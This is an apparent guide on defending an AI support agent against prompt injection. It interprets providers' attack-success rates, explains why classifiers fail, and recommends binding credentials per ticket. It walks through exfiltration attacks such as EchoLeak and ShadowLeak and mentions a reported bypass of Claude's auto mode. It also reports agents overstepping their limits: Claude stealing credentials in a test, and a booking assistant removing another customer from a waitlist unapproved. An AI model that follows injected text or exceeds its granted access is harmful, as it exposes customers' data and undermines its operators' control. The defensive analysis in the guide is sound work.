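The Frontier Model Forum says several parties share responsibility for agent security. Model developers should assess their models' general risks and keep working on defences against injection. Deployers should limit the agent's access, isolate its environment, monitor its behaviour and, where appropriate, keep logs. Tool suppliers and users also have duties. The Forum notes that the possible damage grows with the permissions a user has granted.

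This guidance comes from an organisation whose members sell the models, and it has no legal force. It suits providers by leaving much of the work to their customers. But it largely assigns each task to whoever controls the relevant system, since no provider can narrow the permissions of a lookup tool that runs on the deployer's own servers.

Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the company that decides why and how to use personal data is the controller, and a company that handles the data on its behalf is a processor. The support company would be the controller for its customer records, and its model provider would normally be a processor. Article 32 requires both to take security measures appropriate to the risk, taking into account the state of the art and the cost, and to test those measures regularly. The support company still has these duties when it uses the provider's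 classifier.

Article 32 does not require perfect security. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in December 2023 that a leak does not by itself prove that a controller's measures were inadequate, but that the controller has to prove they were appropriate. The support company would therefore need evidence that its measures suited this agent, and a provider's general test results would be only part of that evidence.

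The provider's commercial terms can settle how the provider and the deployer divide the cost of a leak, but they can't remove the deployer's duties to its customers and regulators. The deployer should check whether the terms limit the provider's liability and whether they require the provider to run the protections described in its documentation. The provider can change these protections without any action by the customer. For example, according to Anthropic's guide, Anthropic may temporarily turn off auto mode from its own servers, and new sessions then start in manual mode.

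The support agent's access to every customer record would be hard to justify under Article 32. Restricting such access is long-established security practice, and Anthropic's guide for developers recommends it.

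## Reading a provider's published attack rates

A company can use a provider's test results as part of the evidence that its defenses suit its agent, but a single percentage means little without the details of the test. In July and September 2026, Anthropic published attack success rates for one model, Claude Opus 5, that range from 0% to 100%.

| Test of Opus 5 | What the rate counts | Safeguards against injection | Attack success rate |
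|---|---|---|---|
| Browser (July) | Scenarios, with 10 attempts in each | On | 0% |
| Gray Swan's benchmark (July) | Single attempts | Off | 0.2% |
| Gray Swan's benchmark (July) | At least one success in 15 attempts | Off | 2.0% |
| Gray Swan's enlarged benchmark (September) | At least one success in 15 attempts | Off | 4.8% |
| Coding, automated attacker (July) | Attempts | Off | 0.56% |
| Coding, stronger automated attacker (September) | Attempts | Off | 90.93% |
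| Coding, stronger automated attacker (September) | Scenarios, with 200 attempts in each | On | 100% |

These figures don't contradict each other, because the tests differed. Five questions bring out the differences:

1. Which surface did the testers attack? A surface is the kind of environment an agent works in. Anthropic tests four: coding, calling tools, operating a computer through its screen, and browsing the web. The invented company's support agent mostly calls tools.
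2. How many attempts did the attacker get? On Gray Swan's July benchmark, Opus 5's rate was ten times higher over 15 attempts than over one.
3. Were the attacks fixed or adaptive? Fixed attacks come from a list that people wrote earlier. An adaptive attacker changes the attack in response to the defence.
4. Were the provider's safeguards on? If so, the company should check that it gets the same safeguards through the interface it uses.
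5. Is the unit an attempt or a scenario? A scenario is one test situation, with a task for the agent and a goal for the attacker, and it counts as broken if any attempt succeeds. With safeguards on, the stronger coding attacker succeeded in only 18% of its attempts against Opus 5, but it broke all 40 scenarios.

Some tests fall between fixed and adaptive. The automated attacker in the table is Gray Swan's tool Shade. For the coding test, Gray Swan trains Shade on the test's own 40 scenarios against earlier Claude models, then runs it against the new model without adapting it.

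Anthropic calls these conditions deliberately permissive because real attackers don't know the target system and each further attempt risks detection. This is less reassuring for a support desk, where anyone can file many tickets and read the replies. In its recent system cards, Anthropic also tests tool use, the surface closest to the support agent, only with the fixed attacks in Gray Swan's benchmark, not with adaptive ones.

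### Claude models in 2026

The newest model, Claude Fable 5.2, came out in November 2026. PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach*, a benchmark from a company that sells security services, reports a 10.0% attack success rate against it, the same as against Opus 5. Anthropic's system card for Fable 5.2 has a section on prompt injection, according to the contents list in Mowshowitz (2026), *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. A company considering the model should use the five questions to assess the figures in that section.

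The published attack rates for Fable 5.1 may no longer apply to Fable 5.2. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Fable 5.2 blocked 55% fewer requests in early tests. That could mean fewer handovers to older models, which accounted for all the successful coding attacks on Fable 5.1.

Claude Opus 5.5, from September, roughly matched or beat Opus 5 on every injection test that Anthropic reported. But Anthropic also warned that the model was more likely than earlier ones to follow some malicious instructions.

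The next table covers four older models. Each cell gives the share of attempts that succeeded, first without safeguards against injection and then with them.

| Model and date of figures | Coding | Computer use | Browser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 (September) | 9.26% → 2.05% | 0.07% → 0.07% | 2.64% → 0% |
| Opus 5 (July) | 0.56% → 0.18% | 0.54% → 0.25% | 3.70% → 0% |
| Opus 4.8 (July) | 7.03% → 2.09% | 7.14% → 5.11% | 31.5% → 0.08% |
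| Opus 4.6 (February) | 0% → 0% | 17.8% → 9.7% | 0.49% → 0.08% |

The models used extended reasoning in every test except Opus 4.6's browser test. Anthropic and Gray Swan changed the tests over time, so the rates in a column are not a reliable record of progress.

Fable 5.1's coding rate of 9.26% looks far worse than Opus 5's mainly because an older fallback model, Opus 4.8, answered 95% of the requests in that test. None of the attacks succeeded in the 369 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself. Against the stronger version of Shade, the rate for Fable 5.1 with its fallback rose to 56.87% of attempts, or 12.80% with safeguards on.

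Fallback probably also explains why Opus 5's rate changed. When Anthropic repeated the original coding test in September, this time with fallbacks included, the rate rose from 0.56% to 2.68%. More than half of Opus 5's requests went to Opus 4.8. Claude Sonnet 5, which never fell back, had a rate of about 0.3% in both months, so the attacks had probably not become stronger.

Opus 4.8 has the most alarming figure in the table, which VentureBeat highlighted when the model came out in May. Without safeguards, 31.5% of browser attacks succeeded. Attacks succeeded in 81 of 129 scenarios without safeguards, and in one scenario with safeguards on.

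In the February test, 0.29% of browser attempts succeeded against Opus 4.6 with extended reasoning on. Opus 4.8's rate was much higher, but the February test used 389 scenarios and a different set of attacks, so the two figures don't show how much of the increase came from the model. Comparing Opus 4.8 with Opus 5 is fairer because both faced the same 129 scenarios. Opus 5's rate was about an eighth of Opus 4.8's.

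The safeguards in that test were Anthropic's injection probes and auto mode. A company that builds its own agent without them should pay more attention to the 31.5% than to the 0.08%.

For Opus 4.6, Anthropic reported that no coding attack succeeded with up to 200 attempts per scenario. In computer use, 17.8% of single attempts succeeded, and 200 attempts broke 11 of 14 scenarios. An earlier attacker had also scored zero in computer use, at least when the model used extended reasoning, and the rate rose only after Gray Swan supplied a stronger attacker. A rate of zero can therefore mean that the attacker was too weak to expose the model's vulnerabilities.

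### Gray Swan's benchmark

Gray Swan built its indirect prompt injection benchmark with several model developers and two government bodies, Britain's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. It collected attacks through public competitions in which people targeted leading models, then removed duplicates and kept attacks that worked on many models. The version used for Fable 5.1 has 37 scenarios and 1,804 attacks across coding, tool use and computer use. The attackers' goals include stealing private data, destroying data and making unintended payments.

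Fable 5.1 had the lowest rate Anthropic reported on this benchmark. An attacker had a 0.1% chance of succeeding in one attempt and a 1.0% chance of succeeding at least once in 15. The 15-attempt rate was 4.1% for computer use, 0.3% for coding and 0.0% for tool use. The best model from another company, Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash, had a rate of 9.2%, and most others were between 24% and 53%.

The comparison between companies isn't exact. Gray Swan tested the Claude models without their safeguards against injection, although the classifiers that block cyber and biology requests stayed on. It tested other companies' models through their public interfaces, which may include extra safeguards. If they do, the figures understate Claude's lead.

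The competitions may also bias the rates, because attackers tailor their attacks to the models they target, and those models tend to do worse on the benchmark afterwards. To avoid this, Anthropic reports only models that were not targets. Its July results also included Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, but Anthropic warned that this model had been a target and that its rate was not directly comparable.

A fixed list of attacks also becomes easier to resist as developers improve their models. Anthropic stopped reporting an earlier Gray Swan benchmark because Claude models had been at or near the best possible score for several releases. Between July and September, Anthropic added nine scenarios and 670 attacks to its results on the newer benchmark, and Opus 5's 15-attempt rate rose from 2.0% to 4.8%. The September run also included fallbacks, but these made little difference to the Fable models' results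 on this benchmark, so the added scenarios and attacks are the likelier cause of the increase.

### OpenAI, Google and Meta

Other companies have published less detail. Early in 2026, VentureBeat compared what three developers disclosed. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.2 gave scores on injection benchmarks but did not break them down by surface or report results for repeated attempts. Google's card for Gemini 3 described improvements over earlier models without giving absolute attack rates. Both companies have since released newer models, so a buyer should check the card for the exact model on offer.

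Many of the comparable figures for these companies come from outside testers. Anthropic reported that, on Gray Swan's July benchmark, attacks succeeded within 15 attempts 20.0% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's most capable model in that series, and 16.5% of the time against Meta's Muse Spark. The rates for the two smaller GPT-5.6 models were 30.4% and 43.9%. A single attempt against Sol succeeded 3.1% of the time, which is higher than the 15-attempt rate for Opus 5.

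FrontierBreach covers newer models and resembles office work more closely. PromptArmor takes tasks from GDPval, a benchmark of professional work, and inserts attacks modelled on ones its researchers have found in real products. One task, for example, is to analyse a bond portfolio and recommend a trading strategy. The attackers' goals include data theft, ransomware and unauthorised changes to systems.

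Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had the lowest attack success rate, at 2.4%, followed by Gemini 4 Argon at 4.3%, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 7.6%, and Fable 5.2 and Opus 5 at 10.0% each. Meta's Muse Wonder was at 15.2%, and xAI's Grok 4.5 had the highest rate, at 91.4%. PromptArmor labels these results "k=5", which in Gray Swan's notation would mean at least one success in five attempts.

Small differences in this ranking may be due to chance. The ranges for Fable 5.2 (±4.2 percentage points) and GPT-6 Astra (±3.8) overlap heavily. Gemini 4 Carbon's lead over Fable 5.2 is more convincing because their ranges don't overlap.

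PromptArmor has a commercial reason to publish high attack rates, and it advertises the benchmark as having the highest success rates against leading models. Anthropic has the opposite incentive. Still, Opus 5 did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol on both benchmarks, although both models had higher attack rates on FrontierBreach (10.0% and 33.3%) than on Gray Swan, with fewer attempts. A buyer can put some trust in a large gap that appears in both benchmarks, but neither benchmark's rates carry over to a support agent.

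### From one attempt to fifteen

An attacker who fails can usually try again. If attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. At Opus 5's July single-attempt rate of 0.2%, the chance over 15 attempts is 1 − 0.998¹⁵, or about 3.0%.

The reported rate was 2.0%. Rounding explains part of the gap, since the true single-attempt rate could be as low as 0.15%, but even that would give 2.2% over 15 attempts. The rest probably comes from the assumption that every attempt has the same chance of success. Some scenarios are easier to attack than others, so successes cluster in them, and a second success in the same scenario doesn't raise the 15-attempt rate.

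Suppose, for example, that one of 25 scenarios gives the attacker a 5% chance per attempt and the other 24 give no chance. The average is still 0.2% per attempt. Over 15 attempts, though, the attacker has a 54% chance of breaking the weak scenario at least once, so the average across all 25 scenarios rises to 2.1%.

GPT-5.6 Sol's figures show the same pattern more strongly. Its 3.1% single-attempt rate would give about 38% over 15 independent attempts, but the reported rate was 20.0%. For Opus 4.6 in computer use, a 17.8% chance per attempt would make at least one success in 200 independent attempts practically certain, but in three of the 14 scenarios no attempt succeeded.

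Clustering lowers the average but leaves a company at higher risk if its agent resembles a weak scenario. In the invented example, that company faces a 54% chance of a successful attack in 15 attempts, not 2%. The formula can also underestimate the risk if the attacker learns from each failure, because later attempts are then more likely to succeed than earlier ones.

### Zero successes in 129 scenarios

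With auto mode on, no browser attack succeeded against Opus 5 in any of the 129 scenarios. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* therefore suggested that the problem might be over, at least in Anthropic's own software. The result is good news, but it doesn't prove that the true success rate is zero.

If attacks would break 2.3% of all scenarios like those in the test, the chance that 129 independent scenarios would all survive is 0.977¹²⁹, or about 5%. Zero failures in 129 scenarios is therefore compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true rate of up to about 2.3%. Dividing three by the number of trials gives approximately the same limit. For Fable 5.1, which had no failures in 110 scenarios, the limit is about 2.7%.

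Counting scenarios is safer than counting attempts, because Anthropic made ten attempts in each scenario, and attempts on the same web page and task are not independent. Treating all 1,290 attempts as separate trials would lower the limit to about 0.23% per attempt, which would be too optimistic.

Even the 2.3% limit holds only if future attacks resemble the tested ones. Anthropic chose the scenarios, and professional red-teamers, people who attack systems to test them, supplied the attacks. In the September version, the red-teamers developed the attacks against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, and Anthropic then applied them to the newer ones. Nobody adjusted the attacks to get past Fable 5.1 or auto mode. The result is also specific to Claude Cowork, the Anthropic product in which the tests ran, and a company's own agent may have neither the probes nor the classifier.

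### Detection rates at 10,000 tickets a day

Vendors also report the share of attacks their detectors catch, and a detector with a high catch rate can still miss many attacks. Suppose again that ten of the invented company's 10,000 daily tickets are hostile, but the detector now catches 99% of them. It misses one every ten days on average, or about 36 a year.

If the detector also has a false positive rate of 0.5%, it stops about 50 harmless tickets a day, or about 18,000 a year. Staff who get used to dismissing false alarms may also let through some of the attacks the detector caught.

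A missed ticket causes a leak only if the model follows its instructions and the tools permit the action. If the model followed the instructions in 0.4% of missed tickets, which was Opus 5's single-attempt rate on Gray Swan's September benchmark, it would do so about once every seven years. At the stronger coding attacker's rate of 90.93%, it would do so 33 times a year.

Neither rate was measured on a support agent, and tickets that get past a detector are probably better disguised than average. The two estimates differ so widely mostly because of the attacker's skill and preparation, which a company can't look up in a system card.

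### Attack success and completed tasks

A support agent that refused every ticket would have an attack success rate of 0%, so readers also need to know how much useful work the agent still does. AgentDojo, a 2024 academic benchmark by Debenedetti and colleagues, measures both. It has 97 ordinary tasks in four simulated settings: an office with email and a calendar, a Slack workspace, a travel service and a bank. Combining these tasks with attackers' goals gives 629 security tests.

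In each test, the agent works on a user's task and meets injected instructions in what a tool returns. Ordinary code then inspects the simulated setting to see what the agent did, such as whether a payment went to the attacker. AgentDojo reports three rates:

- the share of ordinary tasks that the agent completes when there is no attack;
- the share of security tests in which it completes the user's task without carrying out the attacker's goal;
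- the share of security tests in which the attacker's goal is reached.

Together, the three rates show whether a defence blocks attacks while still letting the agent do its job. If a detector shuts the agent down whenever it finds an injection, the third rate falls, but so does the second, because the user's task remains unfinished. False positives also lower the first rate. For the support company, the first rate is the share of ordinary tickets the agent resolves, and the second is the share it still handles correctly when an attacker has planted text in a document it reads.

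AgentDojo's scenarios are public and several years old, so a low attack success rate on its standard attacks is weak evidence of resistance to new ones. Anthropic says Claude models have saturated most public injection benchmarks, meaning their scores are too high to distinguish one model from another. A company can still use AgentDojo's way of measuring with newer attacks.

The injection results for Opus 5 and Fable 5.1 include attack success rates with and without safeguards, but not the corresponding task completion rates. Anthropic came closer in February, when it compared two generations of browser safeguards on Opus 4.6. The newer safeguards produced 15 times fewer false positives in real use, though attacks succeeded in three of the 389 scenarios instead of one. Anthropic didn't give the false positive rate itself, so a company can't work out from this comparison how many of its customers'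 tickets the safeguards would stop.

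## What stays exposed when the provider's classifier is the only defence

The support company could rely on its provider's classifier to catch hostile tickets, without building any controls of its own. There are several objections to this, some much stronger than others. A flaw in Microsoft's workplace assistant is relevant to most of them, because an attack exploiting it got past the assistant's classifier, which was of the same kind.

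### EchoLeak

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions using their company's documents and messages. In January 2025, researchers at Aim Security found that an outsider could steal this data by sending an employee a single email. They named the flaw EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711).

*Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (Ravia, 2025) describes an attack on Copilot that didn't require the employee to click on anything. Copilot searches the employee's material for anything relevant to each question. If the search picked up the attacker's email, its text could lead the model to put private data into a web address in its answer. The employee's browser then loaded the address automatically, which sent the data to the attacker.

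Copilot could search the employee's mailbox, stored files, internal websites and Teams chats. According to Aim Labs' *EchoLeak*, the attack could leak anything that reached the model's prompt, including the whole chat history and any document Copilot had retrieved. It could not reach files the employee had no permission to open.

*EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) describes three protections that failed. Microsoft's injection classifier didn't flag the attacker's email, which looked like ordinary business correspondence. A filter meant to remove external links from Copilot's answers missed some. A browser rule limited which sites the page could load content from, but it allowed a Microsoft service that could forward requests to an outside server.

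In EchoLeak, only the classifier was designed to detect attacks. The link filter and the browser rule were fixed rules of the kind that critics of classifiers recommend, and they had gaps too. EchoLeak is therefore evidence against trusting any single layer, not just classifiers.

Microsoft took about five months to fix the flaw. Goldman (2025), in *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked*, reports that the company attempted a fix in April and found further problems in May. Microsoft completed the repair on its own servers that month, so customers had nothing to install. They learned of the flaw on June 11, when Microsoft and Aim published it.

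There is no evidence that anyone used EchoLeak against a real customer. Microsoft says no customers were affected, and in the vulnerability database entry GCVE (2025), the US cybersecurity agency CISA lists exploitation as "none". The entry also gives severity scores of 9.3 out of 10 from Microsoft and 7.5 from the US National Vulnerability Database. A customer would have had trouble checking Microsoft's statement, because the stolen data would have left in what looked like a routine request to a Microsoft service.

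Aim's researchers have given two different accounts of whether customers could have protected themselves. Ravia wrote that, to the team's knowledge, no administrator setting could have prevented the attack. But the team also wrote in its FAQ that organisations could stop Copilot from using external emails. That setting would have removed the attacker's way in, though it would also have made the assistant less useful.

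### An adaptive attacker can get past the detector

Aim's researchers knew that Copilot had a classifier and wrote their email to get past it. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) found that attackers can get past published defences against prompt injection by adapting to them. Several of the paper's researchers work at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, so they had no obvious reason to exaggerate how weak providers' methods are.

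Newer safeguards have the same problem. Willison (2026) reports in *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode* that the security researcher Johann Rehberger found an attack on Anthropic's auto mode that Rehberger says works 80% of the time.

According to OpenAI, the most effective attacks now resemble the deceptions that fraudsters use on people, so a classifier faces roughly the same problem as detecting a lie, often without the necessary context. OpenAI says that classifiers placed between an agent and the outside world don't usually catch fully developed attacks of this kind. In one 2025 example, an email that read like a routine message about staff records succeeded against ChatGPT in half of the tests.

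This objection is well supported, but it establishes only that a skilled attacker can succeed, not how often one will try.

### The provider does not know who may see a record

Suppose the account holder and a stranger each ask the support company for the latest invoice on the same account, in identically worded tickets. A classifier that reads only the text has to give both tickets the same score, because the information that distinguishes them is in the company's sign-in system. Similarly, if someone asks the agent to send an invoice to an accountant, the classifier can't determine from the wording whether the customer employs that accountant.

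Once the software knows which customer has signed in, it can compare that customer's account number with the one on the requested record. The company could pass this information to the classifier instead, and extra context did improve Anthropic's classifier for tool calls, but using a classifier for this comparison would only add a chance of error. An essay from the technology publisher O'Reilly makes the same argument about payments. Software can check definitively whether a transfer exceeds a fixed limit, however many ways attackers find to disguise an instruction.

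For the support agent, the most serious objection to relying only on the classifier is that even a perfect one may not stop a stranger who asks for someone else's invoice, because the request may not count as an injection. Plain requests were enough to get other people's data from Tenable's booking agent and to take over Instagram accounts through Meta's support assistant.

### Some content never passes through the classifier

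A classifier can't detect hostile text that it never receives. Anthropic, for example, documents no automatic scan of results from a developer's own tools, so the support agent might read tickets and internal documents that no provider-side classifier has checked. The company running the agent can largely fix this by asking the provider what it scans and screening the rest itself, so this gap is a weaker objection than the fact that the provider doesn't know who may see a record.

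Tools that the provider runs create the reverse problem, because the company may be unable to see what they do. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes ShadowLeak, an attack on ChatGPT's Deep Research, an agent that browses the web and writes reports. Researchers connected the agent to a Gmail account and sent that account an email containing hidden instructions. They reported that the agent then sent private data from the inbox to an outside web address in every repetition of their controlled tests.

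The request came from the provider's servers, so it might not have appeared in the user's browser or in an employer's monitoring of staff computers. If the support agent opened links with a web tool that its provider runs, the company's own network logs would not show the request, and the company would have to rely on whatever logs the provider supplied.

### The provider can change its protection

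Providers retune their safeguards after release. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), the company had cautiously tuned its fallback to an older model and was working to reduce false positives as quickly as it could. A provider can retune its injection classifiers too.

Suppose the support company tests its agent in June and the provider adjusts a classifier threshold in August. The June results no longer apply to the agent customers are using, and the company may not know this. It therefore has to repeat its tests regularly, and whenever the provider announces a relevant change.

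On its own, this is a fairly weak reason to distrust the provider. Providers presumably intend most changes as improvements, and Microsoft could fix EchoLeak for everyone without waiting for customers to act. A company's own rules can also change by accident, as when Bankrbot's developers lost their block on messages from Grok, but the company can at least review and test every change to its own code before releasing it.

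### One flaw affects every customer at once

More than 10,000 businesses had connected Copilot to their Microsoft 365 systems by mid-2024, according to Reddy and Gujral. Aim thought any organisation using Copilot's default settings was very likely at risk from EchoLeak. An attacker who found the flaw could have used much the same email against thousands of companies, none of which would have known to take precautions.

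A similar weakness appeared in the same product a year later. The Next Web's *A single click on a Microsoft link could have drained your inbox* describes SearchLeak, a chain of three bugs that the security company Varonis found in Copilot's search feature. An attacker could have stolen emails, calendar entries and files if an employee clicked a link to a genuine Microsoft address. Microsoft says it has fully mitigated the flaw and that users don't need to take any action.

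Sharing a provider also has a benefit, since one fix protects every customer. If 10,000 companies had each needed to install a fix for EchoLeak, some would probably have delayed for months. A company using a shared classifier isn't obviously more at risk on average than one that built its own.

An attack developed against another of the provider's customers might work on the support company's agent the same day, before the provider has fixed the classifier. A restriction on which records the agent can look up would still apply in the meantime.

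### After a miss, nothing limits the loss

The number of records a company loses is the number of successful attacks multiplied by the number of records each one exposes. A better classifier reduces only the number of successful attacks. An attack that gets through can still use the support agent's credential to access all 200,000 customer records.

This matters even if successful attacks are rare. Under the most favourable assumptions in the missed-ticket calculation, the support agent would obey a hostile ticket about once every seven years. That one ticket could lead to many lookups, because nothing in the agent's current design stops it from requesting record after record. The lookup restriction from the company's map would limit the loss to the attacker's own record.

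Some provider protections limit the loss after an attack has fooled the model. OpenAI's Safe Url, for example, checks whether a web request would send information from the conversation to a third party. If so, ChatGPT either asks the user to confirm or blocks the request. The objection therefore applies to classifiers, not to everything providers offer. However, Safe Url wouldn't stop a leak through the support agent's ordinary replies.

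### The case for relying on the provider

Providers have made rapid progress. The Decoder reported that on Gray Swan's benchmark, the chance of a successful attack within 15 attempts fell from 5.5% for Claude Opus 4.8 to 2.0% for Opus 5. A small company couldn't have made that improvement itself, because it can't retrain the model.

OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) is perhaps the best evidence for relying on providers. It describes a model, also called GPT-Red, that OpenAI trained to find successful injections. GPT-Red trained against a range of defending models, which earned rewards for resisting its attacks and completing their original tasks. As the defenders improved, GPT-Red had to find stronger and more varied attacks. OpenAI used as much computing power for this as for some of its largest training runs of that kind.

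GPT-Red found successful attacks against the older model GPT-5.1 in 84% of test scenarios, compared with 13% for human testers. OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6 Sol, which failed against 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct injections. On OpenAI's hardest benchmark for direct injection, the new model failed a sixth as often as the best model from four months earlier. OpenAI found no loss of general ability and no sign that the model had become safer simply by refusing more legitimate requests.

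Providers also see far more attacks than any one customer does. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) explains that the company looks for attacks across its products worldwide and imitates the techniques it finds to improve its defences. Its automated attackers can also read the target model's private reasoning, which outsiders can't. The support company has only its own tickets to learn from. Ravia notes that good collections of real injections are scarce, so a small company would struggle to train a comparable detector.

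A small company may also make mistakes in its own controls, as even Salesforce did. In September 2025, researchers at the security company Noma disclosed ForcedLeak, a flaw that let hostile text from a public web form make a Salesforce agent send out customer data. The data could leave because Salesforce's list of trusted web addresses included an expired domain, which the researchers registered for about five dollars, according to O'Reilly. A company with a handful of developers may be even less likely to keep such a list up to date.

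These are good reasons to buy a detector instead of building one, but they don't show that a detector can replace access controls. The 0.05% figure is for direct injections from the attacker whose methods OpenAI used in training, whereas hostile tickets are indirect injections. When Anthropic tested GPT-5.6 Sol with Gray Swan's indirect attacks, the attack success rate was 20.0% within 15 attempts.

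OpenAI also tested GPT-Red on a live agent that ran a vending machine in its office. After practising on a simulation, GPT-Red achieved all three of its goals against the real agent: it cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, made the agent order another item worth over $100 and offer it for $0.50, and cancelled another customer's order. OpenAI doesn't name the model that ran the machine, so the result doesn't show that GPT-5.6 is vulnerable to these attacks.

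The $0.50 price in the test was the lowest the system allowed, so the fixed minimum held, but it was far too low to protect the owner. A rule that let customers cancel only their own orders would have blocked the cancellation, if the software could verify who was asking. The support agent needs a similar rule for customer records.

The argument about small companies is also weaker for this kind of rule than for detectors. If the support company has a website where customers sign in to see their accounts, its developers have already had to stop customers from opening each other's pages. Applying the same restriction to the agent's lookup tool is much easier than training a classifier. If they make a mistake, the provider's classifier is still in place.

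A year without any known leaks is weak evidence that a classifier is enough protection. If leaks occurred independently at a steady average rate of one a year, an agent would still have about a 37% chance of getting through any given year without one. The company may also have had a leak that it didn't notice. O'Reilly warns that each uneventful day nonetheless makes the next risky connection feel safer.

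### Providers' statements on whether the problem can be solved

In December 2025, OpenAI wrote that prompt injection, like scams and social engineering, is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". It said the nature of the problem makes firm security guarantees difficult, but was optimistic that faster detection and repair could keep reducing the risk. Anthropic had taken a similar position when it released Claude Opus 4.5, calling the problem "far from" solved while aiming for agents that could handle high-value tasks without significant risk from injection.

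The Decoder argued that OpenAI's comparison of prompt injection to scams shifts responsibility onto users, because a company can teach people to recognise scams but only OpenAI can find a technical fix for its models. That criticism is fair if OpenAI means that customers should just be more careful. The comparison is more useful as advice on design, which is how OpenAI used it in March 2026 when it likened an agent to a customer-service worker.

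In the same article, OpenAI wrote that defence can't rely only on filtering inputs. It expects a maximally intelligent model to resist social engineering better than a human worker could, but says using one won't always be practical or affordable. OpenAI's GPT-Red results in July were its most encouraging yet, but it didn't say it had solved the problem. It planned to continue human testing, layered safeguards and real-time monitoring.

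### When relying on the provider is reasonable

A company can manage without a full solution if successful attacks would do little harm. The table compares the support agent with two simpler versions the company could run instead.

| Version of the agent | Worst likely result of a successful injection | Is the provider's protection enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Answers questions from public help pages, with no access to customer records and no tools that change anything | A false or offensive answer | Usually, if outsiders can't edit the help pages |
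| Reads tickets and customer records, but can only assign each ticket to one of a fixed set of categories | A ticket in the wrong queue | Usually, if the software rejects any other output |
| Current design, with access to all 200,000 records and the ability to send replies and open links | Other customers' records in an attacker's hands | No |

The version that answers from public pages has no private data to leak. The version that sorts tickets can read private data but has no useful way to send it out. In both cases, the company could reasonably decide that more controls would cost more than the harm they would prevent. It would need to reconsider if it gave the agent a new tool or data source.

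An agent can seem to meet one of these conditions when it doesn't. Copilot was open only to employees, but it was exposed to hostile input because it read emails from strangers. It also had an outbound channel even though it couldn't send emails, because displaying an answer was enough to send data out.

A company that buys a finished assistant often must rely on the provider for most of its protection, because it can't insert its own code between the model and its tools. The company can still choose which mailboxes and files to connect, and whether the assistant may read messages from outside the company.

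## Limiting the agent's access, tools and outbound connections

Once a company has mapped the paths from hostile text to harm, it can start removing them. Most of this is ordinary software work, and a sensible order is:

1. Bind the agent's credentials to the person or case it is serving.
2. Remove every tool that the job doesn't need.
3. Narrow the remaining tools so that they accept only what the job requires.
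4. Refuse any tool call that no rule allows.
5. Close the outbound channels that the agent doesn't need and restrict the others.

The first four steps apply least privilege, the principle that a program should have only the access its task requires. Binding comes first because it limits the damage even if somebody makes a mistake in a later step.

Governments now give similar advice. In *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026), six security agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the UK and the US tell organisations never to grant an agent broad or unrestricted access, especially to sensitive data. The six include the US National Security Agency and CISA, which announced the joint guidance on May 1, 2026 (CISA, 2026).

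### Why the rules run outside the model

The support company can't rely on standing instructions that tell the agent to look up only the customer who opened the ticket, because those instructions are just more text in the prompt, and the model might follow a hostile ticket instead. In September 2026, specialists from Amazon's cloud business AWS and the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, warned that prompts can be "bypassed, ignored, or overridden". *Your AI agent's system prompt is not a security control* (Pogorelec, 2026) summarises their alternative, in which the company's existing access system should limit each query to what the user may see, and software should filter the results before they reach the model. An agent acting for a person shouldn't get records that the person can't get through the normal application.

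A model can fail badly when it is the only control. In a February 2026 exercise at Anthropic, a researcher tricked a colleague into giving Claude Code a prompt that looked like routine work but told it to steal cloud credentials. Claude did so in 24 of 25 attempts, according to Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*. Anthropic's defences inside the model depend heavily on what the user wants, and here the user had supplied the instructions. A support agent is in the same position whenever the customer is the attacker. Anthropic concludes that only limits on the agent's environment work in such a case, by blocking the outgoing request and keeping the credentials out of reach.

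As O'Reilly points out, asking a second model to approve each action would bring back the same weakness, so ordinary code should do the check. The action has to arrive as a tool call with named fields, because code can't reliably interpret a paragraph. If a customer writes that the company owes them $80, the model can extract the figure, but the code should compare it with the company's own records before sending any money.

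### One ticket, one record

The support agent's credential currently opens all 200,000 customer records. The company can replace it with a temporary credential for each ticket:

1. The customer signs in to the company's website and opens a ticket. The website stores the verified account number separately from the ticket's text.
2. When the agent starts on the ticket, the company's software issues a credential that works only for that account and expires after a few minutes.
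3. The agent calls a lookup tool that has no field for a customer's name or number. The tool's code attaches the credential, which never enters the prompt.
4. The database compares the account number in the credential with the one on each record and returns only the match.

The agent can now look up only the customer who opened the ticket, rather than any customer, which cuts the number of records it can reach from 200,000 to one. A hostile ticket can still lead the model to try to get someone else's record, but the model has no tool call that can request it.

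Many databases offer row-level security, which filters records according to who is asking and protects the data whichever tool makes the request. The tool's code could do this filtering instead, but then a bug in that code might expose every record.

The check also has to run on every request. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe a hypothetical support agent whose software decides at start-up what the agent may do and then reuses that decision. An attacker takes over a scheduling component, and the agent then uses sensitive account functions because nothing checks its permission again. From there, the attacker reaches the agents that handle billing and refunds. The agencies recommend a central check for each request and credentials that expire when the job is complete.

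An agent's changes to records need the same restriction as its lookups. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) discussed a news report about an AI assistant that someone used to book gym classes. The assistant removed another customer from a waiting list, which its user hadn't explicitly approved and which it couldn't undo. There was no sign of prompt injection. A booking system that let customers change only their own bookings should have refused the request, regardless of why the assistant made it.

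Binding makes the agent less useful. An emailed ticket has no verified sign-in, and the sender can forge the From address. The agent could answer such tickets from public help pages or ask the customer to sign in. Some legitimate cases involve two accounts, such as a parcel delivered to the wrong customer, and those would have to go to staff.

### Removing and narrowing the tools

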